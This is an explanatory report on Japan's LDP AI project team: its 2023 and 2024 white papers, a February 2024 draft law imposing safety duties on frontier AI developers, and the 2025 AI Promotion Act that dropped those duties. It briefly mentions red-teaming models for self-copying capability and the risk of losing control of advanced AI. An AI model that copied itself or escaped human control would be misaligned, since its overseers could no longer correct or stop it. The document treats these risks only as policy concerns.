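# Japan's LDP AI Project Team: its AI White Papers and the path to the 2025 AI Promotion Act

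## What was the project team, and what did its 2023 and 2024 white papers recommend?

The Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI was a policy group inside Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has led most Japanese governments since 1955. The LDP formed the team in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, chaired it. The team had no power to make law, but it advised a party in office, and it published its recommendations to the government in two AI White Papers, in April 2023 and April 2024. A working group of outside experts helped write the recommendations. In February 2024, lawyers and a law professor from that group also drafted a law with binding duties for developers of the most powerful AI models. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025 without those duties or the penalties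 that would have enforced them.

The difference between hard law and soft law is central to much of this history. Hard law means binding rules that the state can enforce, for instance with a fine, while soft law means guidelines that firms follow voluntarily, because customers expect it or because the firms want to avoid binding rules. Until 2023 Japan had relied mainly on soft law for AI, and the team's two papers are largely an argument about how far that could continue.

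### From the party to the prime minister

An LDP project team hears from outside experts and then writes a proposal. The proposal goes to the party's Policy Research Council, whose approval makes it party policy, and party representatives hand it to the prime minister, who is normally also the LDP's president. Party policy does not bind the government, but by long custom the cabinet clears its bills with the party's policy bodies before sending them to parliament, so officials have good reason to read what those bodies have endorsed.

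The team belonged to the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, under Takuya Hirai. It gave its AI white paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023, along with one on "web3" (internet services that run on blockchains), according to a party news item that nishio posted in machine translation in *AI web3 White Paper*. Taira, who chaired the teams behind both papers, announced on Twitter that the Policy Research Council had approved them and that they were now LDP policies. The party routinely hands proposals to the prime minister. In November 2025, for example, Prime Minister Takaichi received its proposal on growth strategy, as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan recorded in *Handing Over of a Proposal from the Liberal Democratic Party's Headquarters* (2025).

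Outsiders see much less of the stage before the handover. In the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言* (a proposal on the organisation and running of its digital headquarters), advisers whom the party calls reverse mentors reviewed the headquarters. They liked the access to experts and the fact that members debated without regard to seniority. They also complained that the party released hardly any of the meeting papers, that good discussion stayed inside the ruling party, and that nobody could tell what became of problems raised in the meetings. The team's influence is hard to trace for the same reason, since most of the bargaining behind the published proposals is not public.

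### Founding, people and hearings

According to the white paper, the team began on 3 February 2023. *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a newsletter on the draft law by the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai, puts the launch in January. The difference may only reflect the time between the party's decision to form the team and its first meeting. In the Liberal Democratic Party's second white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), the team wrote that it had grasped the overwhelming impact of generative AI from late autumn 2022, when people first began to talk about ChatGPT. The team did not exist then, whichever founding date is correct. Its future members may well have noticed the impact, but the passage is the party's account of itself, and its other claims need the same care.

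Akihisa Shiozaki, an LDP member for Ehime, was secretary general of both the AI team and the web3 team, according to a speaker's biography for a July 2023 conference, WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki* (2023). Before entering politics, he was a corporate crisis-management lawyer who handled government investigations, product recalls and trade-secret theft. He was also a senior policy adviser in the prime minister's office in 2006 and 2007. His knowledge of how regulators investigate companies and how the government works from the inside may help to explain why a group set up to promote AI went on to produce a draft statute.

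The team held seven hearings before it finished the first paper and listed 34 more meetings between April 2023 and April 2024. The guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who had by then begun to warn publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the team on 10 April 2023 and met Kishida on the same trip.

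Altman told reporters that he was considering opening an office in Japan and offering more services in Japanese (Taipei Times, 2023). Newshub's *OpenAI CEO considers opening office in Japan as its government eyes adoption* (2023) reported that he also spoke of making the models better for Japanese language and culture. Italy had just temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, while Japan's government spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, said that Japan would evaluate whether to introduce it. OpenAI opened a Tokyo office a year later, with a version of GPT-4 for Japanese that ran up to three times faster than GPT-4 Turbo. It named Toyota Connected, Daikin and Rakuten among its customers, along with the city of Yokosuka, which had given nearly all its employees access to ChatGPT.

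The team had chosen the subject of its first white paper before Altman visited. A draft of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), marked strictly confidential, is dated 30 March, eleven days before he arrived. It already opens with ChatGPT and the promise of foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks). Altman may have influenced late edits.

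### The 2023 paper: a new strategy, and a warning about drifting from the West

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the final summary, is in a file dated 13 April, about ten weeks after the team was founded. It begins with what experts had told the team. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, thought that nearly all existing white-collar work would probably be affected. Hiroaki Kitano, who headed Sony Computer Science Laboratories, compared the moment to the inventions of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet, and said the change was now happening at explosive speed. The team concluded that foundation models could start a new round of economic growth, and that Japan needed a new national strategy to benefit from it.

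The government's existing plan, AI Strategy 2022, dated from before ChatGPT. The team also wanted a lead body in government, because responsibility for AI was spread across ministries. The government's first meeting of its officials on AI, held later that month, included the Digital Agency, the ministries for communications, education and the economy, the cybersecurity centre, the intellectual property office and the privacy regulator.

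The team recommended that Japan build up shared computing power, since training a foundation model takes large numbers of specialised chips that few universities or start-ups can buy alone. It also recommended that Japanese firms use foreign models rather than wait for domestic ones, while research at home continued. This was realistic given Japan's position in 2023, but a country that builds its services on foreign models depends on companies whose training choices it cannot see and whose prices it does not set. Domestic research can reduce that dependence, but only slowly. The paper also called for thorough use of AI in public administration and for encouraging private firms to adopt it.

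In the last chapter, on regulation, the team was less relaxed than Japan's reputation for light rules would suggest. It pointed to the plausible falsehoods in language models' answers and the spread of sophisticated fakes. The United States and Europe were already working on rules, and the team wrote that it was time to reconsider how far Japan's approach differed from theirs. Until then the difference had arguably helped, because firms could experiment, but the team expected that it would soon do Japan more harm than good. This is plausible, since a Japanese company that sells in Europe has to meet European requirements whatever the law at home, and a public that distrusts a technology is slow to use it.

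The 2023 white paper named three areas where the government should consider legislation: serious violations of human rights, national security, and interference in democratic processes. These broad categories are defined by what is harmed, not by the power of the underlying model, so they could cover both a biased system for screening job applicants and a campaign of fake political videos. The effort to regulate developers of the largest models came later, with the draft law of February 2024.

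### December 2023: a request for an institute, and for law behind the guidelines

On 14 December 2023, before the second white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters issued a shorter urgent proposal on AI safety and use, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*. By then the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries had begun under Japan's presidency to address advanced AI, had produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct. The party praised the government for this but added that the world was already looking beyond rulemaking. Britain had hosted an AI summit, Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes, and agencies from 18 countries had written guidelines for secure AI development.

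It made four requests. Japan should issue guidelines for its own AI businesses, following the Hiroshima documents, and work towards legislation to make sure firms complied. The government should quickly create a cross-ministry AI safety institute, with experts in AI, national security and cybersecurity, to develop standards, do research and train people. It should provide the funding, including for technology against disinformation. It should also give its AI teams dedicated staff, because their officials were doing the work alongside their regular posts.

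The document is short, and its request for legislation is easy to miss. Read literally, the request would have given legal backing to the guidelines as a whole, going well beyond the three areas of the previous April. Four months later, the team made a narrower request.

### The 2024 paper: "the world's most AI-friendly country"

In its second white paper, dated 11 April 2024 and subtitled "Towards the world's most AI-friendly country", the team called the new period Stage II. The first half of the paper covers competitiveness, under the headings of use, research and infrastructure. The infrastructure part deals with data centres and two public machines: ABCI, an AI supercomputer at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and Fugaku, the research institute RIKEN's flagship supercomputer. In 2023 the team had asked for shared computing power only in general terms.

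The second half of the 2024 white paper covers safety. The team recommended using voluntary guidelines as the base and keeping hard law to the minimum needed for extremely high risks. In 2023 its test for hard law had been the kind of harm, but now it was the severity, which would leave most uses of AI to voluntary guidelines. In February, Atsumi & Sakai had described a general mood in favor of adapting rules to changing risks without strict regulation in advance. The communications and economy ministries had published draft guidelines for business in January, which became the AI Guidelines for Business in April, the same month as the white paper. These guidelines are voluntary and apply to AI businesses generally, with added expectations for advanced models that largely follow the Hiroshima documents. By contrast, the draft law that the working group had brought to the team in February would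 have bound only a few large developers.

The 2024 white paper has a separate heading for disinformation made with generative AI, which concerned the team particularly in elections. Interference in democratic processes had already been a concern in 2023, and the December proposal had asked the government to develop technology against false information.

The team most clearly wanted no change on copyright. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the uses it lists. In principle, a company, even a commercial one, therefore needs no permission to copy a million novels so that a model can extract statistical patterns from them. The article does not cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright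 owner's interests, such as copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The usual rules on infringement also still apply if a model produces something similar to an existing work and derived from it.

The team supported keeping the law as it was. This appeals to developers because few countries permit training so clearly. Illustrators and writers can object that the test applies to each act of copying, while the harm to them comes from a finished system that competes with their work. The government did not dismiss this complaint. Keguan Japan (2023) reported that the government's intellectual property plan of June 2023 called for work on protecting creators' rights alongside progress in AI. In practice, the law's effect depends on how courts and officials read "unreasonably prejudice", and the white paper proposed no change to that phrase.

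The 2024 paper contains very little about loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. None of the headings in its safety chapter is about this; they cover governance, disinformation, further safety work and intellectual property. Bengio was among the speakers, but the subject did not become a main theme. "Extremely high risks" could in principle include it, as could "national security" in the 2023 paper, but a reader not already thinking of the danger would be unlikely to notice it there. The white papers' case for binding rules rests on crime, fakes, rights and security, and a law based on that case need not take into account how capable a model is.

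### How many of the 2023 recommendations came true, and why

The team wrote in the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 paper that most of its 2023 recommendations had been realised, and it called the first white paper the "big bang" of Japanese AI. The December proposal was a little more careful, saying that the 2023 paper "and other things" had prompted the government to speed up. It listed the results as the Hiroshima AI Process, the AI Strategy Council and two teams of officials. These all came after April 2023, but it is harder to establish whether the paper brought them about.

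The AI Strategy Council is the strongest case. On 9 May 2023, the day he received the white paper, Kishida announced this body of experts and officials at a meeting with six younger guests from business and policy, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The council first met two days later, and Kishida told officials to speed up work on AI for the government's June economic policy guidelines, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023). The handover itself cannot have prompted the council's creation, because a government does not recruit eight experts and assemble half a dozen ministers or their deputies in two days. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), confirm that the AI Strategy Team, the group of officials under the prime minister's adviser Hideki Murai, had already met on 24 April to discuss ministries' use of ChatGPT and preparations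 for the G7.

That still leaves eleven days between the white paper's final summary and the officials' first meeting. The membership list in the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) includes Matsuo, as chair, Kitano and Atsushi Okada. Matsuo and Kitano had both spoken to the project team, and Okada, a lawyer, was in its working group, so three of the council's eight experts had ties to the team. They quite likely brought ideas from the team's discussions to the council. The party and the government were both looking for AI experts in the spring of 2023, so they may also simply have called the same people.

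The *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, the AI Strategic Council's first product, reads much like the white paper. The council compared generative AI to the internal combustion engine, as Kitano had, and called developing computing resources and data the government's most important task. It also wanted government agencies to take the lead in using AI. The council was milder than the team on regulation. It wanted developers, providers and users to assess and govern their own risks first, existing law to deal with what it could, and the government to study other countries if existing law fell short. It listed seven examples of risk, from leaks of confidential information to unemployment, and did not adopt the team's three areas for legislation.

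The claim that the white paper led to the Hiroshima AI Process is weak, because other causes are enough to explain it. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and would have had to deal with ChatGPT in any case. Newshub reported that Taro Kono, the digital minister, already wanted a G7 message on AI in April. ChatGPT dominated the G7 digital ministers' meeting at the end of that month, and a participant told the Asia News Network (2023) that the discussions were "very intense". The leaders then agreed at their Hiroshima summit to create the process, as Komiya (2023) reported in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. Keguan Japan traced the leaders' instruction to the ministers' statement and to earlier work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

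In December 2023, eight months after the white paper, the party asked for an AI safety institute and pointed to British and American models. The government set up Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which develops ways of evaluating AI safety, in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025) gives growing international interest in AI safety as the reason for creating it. The party's proposal probably sped up the institute's creation, but the idea came from abroad. The guidelines for business are a similar case, since the party noted in its December text that the government was already considering them.

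"Most" is therefore fair for the recommendations on institutions and promotion, with some reservations. Japan had a lead body by May 2023, but in December the party was still complaining that the body lacked full-time staff. Government use of AI grew slowly at first and then a great deal. The Cabinet Office (2026) put the number of government employees in the rollout of GENAI, the government's own AI system, at 180,000. The claim is wrong for legislation, because when the team published its second paper, Japan had no AI statute for any of the three areas the team had named a year before.

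The team's influence shows most clearly in the wording of the government's AI plan of July 2026, which states the aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Officials had the second white paper available, since the communications ministry had put it on its website as reference material.

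## What would the draft Basic Act have required of frontier AI developers?

The draft Basic Act would have placed seven duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models of their time. The Japanese state could have inspected developers and punished those that broke the rules. The draft was an outline, without the articles of a finished bill. Five volunteers from the working group of the Liberal Democratic Party's project team set it out in a 19-page Japanese slide deck dated February 2024. They were the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. (The English version of the 2024 white paper garbles several of these names.)

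They presented the outline to the project team on 16 February 2024. It was a private proposal, as Atsumi & Sakai called it, not a party or government bill. The press made it sound more official. The Reuters article *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* described a plan for the party to propose a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI.

The drafters knew the government's voluntary approach well. Maruta had helped compile the AI Guidelines for Business as a member of a government committee, according to *About Hayato Maruta*, his profile in the legal directory Chambers. Ikegai had briefed the project team on European and American information law two weeks earlier.

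### The case for hard law

The drafters began by arguing that Europe, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines to binding rules for frontier models, while Japan still relied mainly on soft law. Many people shared this view at the time. A year later, Hiroki Habuka recalled in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that major new AI rules had seemed imminent across the developed economies.

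The drafters' best example was the EU, whose institutions had reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. The Act banned some uses of AI, regulated high-risk ones and required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with extra duties for models that posed systemic risk. Fines could reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. China's binding rules on generative AI services had been in force since August 2023. They provided for government inspections, penalties and safety assessments of services that could sway public opinion.

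The American example was weaker because American hard law consisted largely of an executive order and a proposed rule. President Biden's order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, as the drafters acknowledged, and President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The drafters put more weight on the rule, which the Commerce Department had proposed on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to keep records and report when customers rented computing power to train powerful models. The rule rested on emergency economic powers, although the drafters traced it to the Defense Production Act, which was the basis for a separate requirement that developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

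The drafters gave two scenarios of what could go wrong if Japan alone had no such law. In Scenario A, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process develops a frontier model, and services built on it spread in Japan. The government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, or how the company handles information, so it cannot assess the risk. The drafters thought this could become a serious problem for economic security.

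A similar case arose in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, low-cost model. CSIS noted that many Japanese technology companies began to build their own versions of it. They could do so because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore test the model without the company's help, although testing could not reveal everything about its training data. The draft law would probably not have helped much more. A developer with no office or assets in Japan can ignore a letter from the Japanese government, and the outline placed no duties on Japanese businesses that sell services built on the developer's model.

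Scenario B concerns a large American developer that normally follows the Hiroshima documents and voluntarily gives the Japanese government some information. When something goes wrong, the company deals first with American and European regulators, who have legal powers, and gives them the details. The Japanese government gets less information, and gets it later, and the harm in Japan may grow in the meantime.

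This is the better argument, because large American developers have customers in Japan and would probably obey a Japanese law. But a legal right to information would not by itself ensure that Japan got answers first, because a company in a crisis is likely to respond to its home government first, and then to whichever regulator can hurt it most.

### Seven duties, taken from the White House commitments

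Under the draft, the state would designate developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose as "specified AI foundation model developers". Atsumi & Sakai understood this to exclude small models and start-ups. Each designated developer would have to set up systems to meet seven duties.

The drafters took these duties from promises that American companies had already made. Seven leading developers agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The deck has a side-by-side comparison, which in shortened form looks like this:

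| Duty in the draft Basic Act | US commitment of 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Test the safety of AI in particularly high-risk areas, both in-house and with outsiders | Internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for misuse, societal risks and national security |
| Share information about risks with other companies and the government | Share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
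| Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights | Invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders |
| Promote the detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties | Encourage outsiders to find and report problems, for instance with bounties |
| Adopt a way of telling users that generative AI is in use | Let users know when AI has made audio or visual content, through watermarks or records of origin |
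| Publish the AI's capabilities and limits | Report capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses |
| Promote research on the risks of AI to society | Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy |
| (none) | Develop frontier AI to help address society's greatest challenges |

The commitment missing from the draft covers work such as cancer detection and climate research. No reason was given, but a likely one is that it would be hard to enforce. An official can check whether a company has tested its model, but would struggle to justify fining it for doing too little about cancer. A separate part of the outline, on promotion, made the state responsible for a similar task, along with research grants, training for AI specialists and a stronger AISI.

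Companies that had made the commitments would have found it hard to call the draft Act's duties unreasonable. The White House had described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations in the US, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The draft Act proposed similar binding obligations for Japan.

The Japanese versions are much shorter and omit some important detail. The American text on red-teaming lists biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and the capacity of models to copy themselves. The outline mentions only "particularly high-risk areas". On cybersecurity, the American companies promised to restrict access to model weights to staff who needed it and to watch for insider threats, while the outline mentions only investment. The duty to inform users is wider than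 the American commitment in one respect, since it could cover text as well as sound and pictures. It may also be weaker, because a notice inside an app is lost when someone copies the output elsewhere, whereas a good watermark stays with the output.

The American commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, but a Japanese threshold based on scale could have covered existing models too.

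### Co-regulation, and the platform law behind it

The drafters meant the duties to be abstract. Developers or their industry bodies would write and publish the detailed standards, drawing on the EU's AI Act and American guidance. Atsumi & Sakai explained that under this approach, called co-regulation, the government decides what companies must do and the private sector decides how. Industry would decide, for example, how often to red-team a model or how strong its cybersecurity should be. The drafters pointed to the EU, where the AI Act sets general requirements and private standards bodies turn them into technical specifications.

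Engineers can revise a testing standard much faster than parliament can amend a law. But companies could simply adopt their existing practices as the standard, and because the world has only a handful of frontier developers, there might be nobody else who knows enough to object.

Each designated developer would report regularly on its compliance, either to the state or to a third party such as the AISI. The state would review the reports, could hear from outside stakeholders, and would publish its evaluation. It could ask a developer to correct shortcomings. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further information and inspect the developer's premises. The state could also impose criminal penalties and surcharges, which are financial penalties that an agency levies. Private certifiers, if the scheme had any, could suspend or withdraw a certificate.

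Under this scheme, developers would have needed no licence, and no approval before releasing a model. Atsumi & Sakai noted that, unlike the European rules, the draft did not envisage immediate bans on particular models or services because of their content. The state would have supervised how companies managed risk, but the outline gave it no explicit power to stop a release.

The draft is inconsistent about what the state could punish. The detailed slides propose penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order, while the one-page summary at the end of the deck proposes them for breaching "duties" or an order. Under the slides' wording, a developer that honestly reported weak safety tests would face no penalty unless it then defied an order, but under the summary's broader wording, the weak tests could themselves be an offence.

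The domestic model was the Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, in force since 2021. The economy ministry designates the largest online marketplaces and app stores by sales in Japan, including those of Amazon, Rakuten, Apple and Google. The designated companies must disclose their terms to the businesses that sell through them, set up fair procedures in line with ministry guidance, and report every year. The ministry reviews the reports, hears from sellers and others, and publishes its assessment. The fine for defying an order is at most ¥1 million, too little to deter a company the size of Apple, so the act relies mostly on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

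The AI draft follows this design closely, but false reports may be harder to catch. Sellers on a marketplace know how it treats them and can tell the ministry if its report is false. A frontier developer's customers cannot see whether it protects its model weights or how thoroughly it has tested whether its models can help users with weapons. The reviewers would have had to check this themselves, and the AISI had only just opened.

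### What the drafters left open

The drafters listed their unanswered questions, beginning with whether regulating foundation model developers was necessary and permissible. The law's effectiveness would have depended on the answers to several of the others.

The draft did not yet specify a measure of scale. Its examples were the number of parameters (another name for weights), the training data and whether the model was general-purpose. Size is easy to write into a law but is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to get more out of smaller models. CSIS described DeepSeek's model as small-scale and high-performing, so a threshold set with the large American developers in mind might have missed the best real example of Scenario A. A general-purpose test would leave out specialised models, such as one for designing proteins, however hazardous they were.

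The drafters also hadn't decided whether developers should notify the government that they met the threshold or whether the state should designate them itself. The platform act can use sales, which appear in a company's accounts, but AI developers often keep the size of their models secret. The government would therefore need either honest notifications, with a sanction for companies that failed to notify, or the power to investigate before designation. The drafters raised both possibilities.

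Geographical reach mattered even more, because nearly all the frontier developers were foreign. One option was to cover only models used in services provided in Japan, which would still apply to an American company whose model runs inside a Japanese bank's software. Enforcement would be difficult, because Japanese officials cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without American consent. They can inspect a Tokyo sales office, but it is unlikely to hold the test results.

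The drafters also asked whether developers should publish their compliance reports or give them only to the government. A company can be franker in a confidential report, especially about dangerous capabilities that criminals could exploit. But outside researchers could not check confidential reports, and the public would have to rely on the state's published evaluation. With a small and inexperienced body reviewing the reports, some public disclosure would probably have been worth the loss of frankness.

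The draft also left open the size of the fines and which conduct would count as a crime. If the fines had resembled those in the platform act, the largest developers could have treated them as a minor cost, and in Scenario B a company would still have had good reason to respond to EU regulators before Japanese ones. Fines on the European scale would have changed that, but they would have met much stronger opposition. The draft gave no date for the law to take effect.

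### How far the April 2024 white paper endorsed it

The Liberal Democratic Party's white paper, published eight weeks later, backed the idea of a law and left its content to the government. In the introductory chapter, the team wrote only that Japan needed to consider such a law. In the safety chapter, however, it wrote that AI must not be a black box in some situations, and that minimal legal obligations on safety and transparency were necessary for developing AI that could threaten public safety. It formally recommended that the government establish the "minimum necessary" legal framework for models with extremely high risks, based partly on the thinking in the volunteers' draft.

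The team also recommended that the government examine and clarify which models the framework should cover and what duties it should impose, in light of developments abroad and the Hiroshima talks. The drafters had tried to answer these questions. The team asked the AISI to study third-party certification, which the drafters had left undecided. It printed the drafters' one-page summary as an appendix and called the proposal a tentative plan. The white paper mentions inspections and penalties for developers only in that appendix.

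## How did the proposal lead to the AI Promotion Act, and what was left out?

The government accepted the idea of a basic law on AI but changed its contents. By November 2024, nine months after the volunteers presented the draft Basic Act, officials had outlined a bill to promote AI research and use, with no special duties for frontier developers, no inspections and no penalties. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, parliament passed it on 28 May, and the government promulgated it as Act No. 53 on 4 June.

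### The study group

In May 2024, a month after the second white paper, the government's AI Strategy Team published a paper on its approach to AI regulation. In July the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group, a panel of 14 experts under the AI Strategy Council, to examine whether Japan needed an AI law.

The group's process was short, according to the meeting record in its interim report. After an opening session on 2 August, the group heard from 15 companies, researchers and public bodies between 23 August and 12 September. They included Google, Microsoft and Meta, the Japanese AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks, and the city of Kobe, which had passed its own AI ordinance. OpenAI was not among them. The group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a draft report in two sessions, one held jointly with the Council. After a public comment period, the two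 bodies adopted the interim report on 4 February 2025. The group officially held seven meetings on six days, and had a text to discuss on two of those days.

Of the five people who wrote the draft Basic Act, Atsushi Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council, and Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai sat on the study group. The government therefore had every opportunity to learn about their proposal and must have left the duties out deliberately. The study group's account of earlier work in Japan listed the government's own papers but not the party's.

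### What the experts concluded about binding duties

In the interim report, the Council and the study group recommended that the government respect companies' autonomy and use binding rules only where it could not expect companies to address a problem voluntarily. They acknowledged that penalties make rules easier to enforce. But penalties can also hold back the field they apply to, and lawmakers need time to define exactly what is forbidden. The Council and the study group added that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them too hesitant about research and new services. They thought even a law without penalties could have some effect by stating companies' responsibilities.

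The experts did not settle which models a stricter law would cover, which the April white paper had asked the government to clarify. Other countries used computing power or the number of users as a threshold. The experts noted that some capable models no longer depended on scale and concluded that the criteria needed more thought.

The proposal called for a law with two purposes: to give a central government body clear authority to coordinate AI policy, and to let the government ask companies for information, particularly after a serious incident. This would apply to foreign companies too, since they supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan, and the proposal suggested approaching them through their Japanese branches.

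The experts also listed the existing laws that dealt with each risk of AI. Fraud with a cloned voice falls under the Penal Code, for example, and a faulty self-driving car under the road vehicle and product liability laws. The draft report of December 2024 listed no law for two risks: that a person absorbed in conversations with an AI might commit suicide, and that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human). By February the experts had listed the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention for the first, although that law mainly sets out public policy and was not written with AI companies in mind. They still listed no law for loss of control and proposed no new rule for it. They left the use of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the ministries responsible for security.

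### The bill came before the report

Cabinet Office papers that a Japanese lawyer has put online show that officials had settled the AI bill's basic design before the study group saw a draft report. The Cabinet Office used the papers to explain the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the government's bills before the cabinet approves them.

The Cabinet Office's paper of November 2024 already contains an outline of all 28 articles. Officials compared it with a 2014 law on promoting medical research and new health industries, which they had used as a model. They argued that Japan needed a separate AI law because its existing basic laws covered either research or the use of digital technology, while AI moved from research to use very quickly. Those laws also lacked provisions on national security. This argument supports better coordination within government but gives no reason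 to regulate developers. The outline had no category for developers of powerful models.

By November, the bill no longer included binding duties, although they may have come up in earlier discussions. The experts' report in February justified a choice that officials had already made, but it left the subject open by recommending that the government keep studying what future risks might require.

Officials did strengthen one provision. The 2014 law only required companies to "endeavour" to cooperate with the government, whereas the AI bill required them to cooperate. In its January 2025 explanation, the Cabinet Office wrote that companies that use AI link research to everyday life, so their cooperation was important for getting the technology into society. It did not mention safety in justifying the duty.

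In the same paper, the officials defended voluntary guidelines by arguing that existing international norms did not require countries to adopt compulsory measures. That is true of the Hiroshima documents, but they also leave countries free to go further.

### What the Act provides

The Act is short and mostly concerns what the government should do. According to the English text from Japanese Law Translation (2025), it sets up an AI strategy headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, with the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy as deputies. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopts. The state must also promote research, training and education, and help researchers and companies share computing facilities and data.

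Four provisions matter most for the comparison with the draft Basic Act:

- Article 7 applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in business. They are to try to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures.
- Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines in keeping with international norms.
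- Article 16 tells it to follow developments in AI, analyse cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and give guidance, advice and information based on what it finds.
- The review clause tells the government to examine how the Act is working and take further measures if necessary.

Article 7 applies in the same way to a company training a frontier model and a hairdresser who takes bookings through a chatbot. Universities and other research bodies come under Article 6, under which they need only endeavour to cooperate, so a developer's legal position could depend on whether it was offering a product or just doing research.

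The headquarters can request documents and explanations under a detailed provision that covers only public bodies. A second paragraph lets it ask anyone else for cooperation if there is a particular need. In January the Cabinet Office described this as a way of consulting outside experts.

| | Draft Basic Act, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers that the state designates, according to the scale and purpose of their models | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, with separate provisions for research bodies and citizens |
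| Duties | Seven, including safety testing, cybersecurity and sharing information on risks | Cooperation with government measures, and efforts to make good use of AI |
| Detailed standards | Industry writes them | The government issues non-binding guidelines |
| Reporting | Regular reports on compliance, which the state reviews | No regular reports |
| Inspection | Officials can demand information and enter premises after a breach or an incident | No power to inspect |
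| Sanctions | Orders to correct shortcomings, surcharges and criminal penalties | None |

### If a foreign developer refuses to answer

Suppose criminals use a foreign company's model to break into the computers of several Japanese hospitals. The government asks the company how it tested the model for this kind of misuse and why its safeguards failed, and the company declines to answer.

If the state had designated the company under the draft Basic Act, officials could have demanded the information, inspected its premises, ordered it to correct any shortcomings, and punished it for disobeying the order. In practice, they might have been able to reach only the company's sales office in Tokyo. If the model had been too small for designation, they would have had none of these powers.

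The government can point out that Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act requires the company to cooperate. Refusing would break the law, but the Act attaches no consequence to it. Officials could still question the hospitals and Japanese firms that sell services built on the model, ask the AISI to test it, and publish a warning. The Act does not mention naming an uncooperative company, but its wording on providing information seems broad enough to allow it. Bad publicity could drive away customers, and this would work against a small developer as well as a large one. The police could pursue the hackers under existing criminal law, but that would not necessarily reveal what the developer had known.

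The upper house's Cabinet Committee raised this problem in a 20-point resolution on 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed. The committee asked the government to study effective measures for dealing with foreign companies and with any company that ignored guidance, and then to take any necessary steps. If new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, the government should consider regulation in proportion to the risk. The committee also asked officials not to place excessive burdens on companies when investigating them.

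The resolution's first point calls for research on AI alignment, which the committee described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The word "alignment" does not appear in the Act. Such resolutions are not legally binding on the government, though ministers usually promise to respect them.

### Why the government left the duties out

The government's public case for the bill began with Japan's weakness in AI. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill ranks Japan twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States. In Japan, 9% of people used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. About 47% of Japanese companies used it for work, compared with 73% of German companies.

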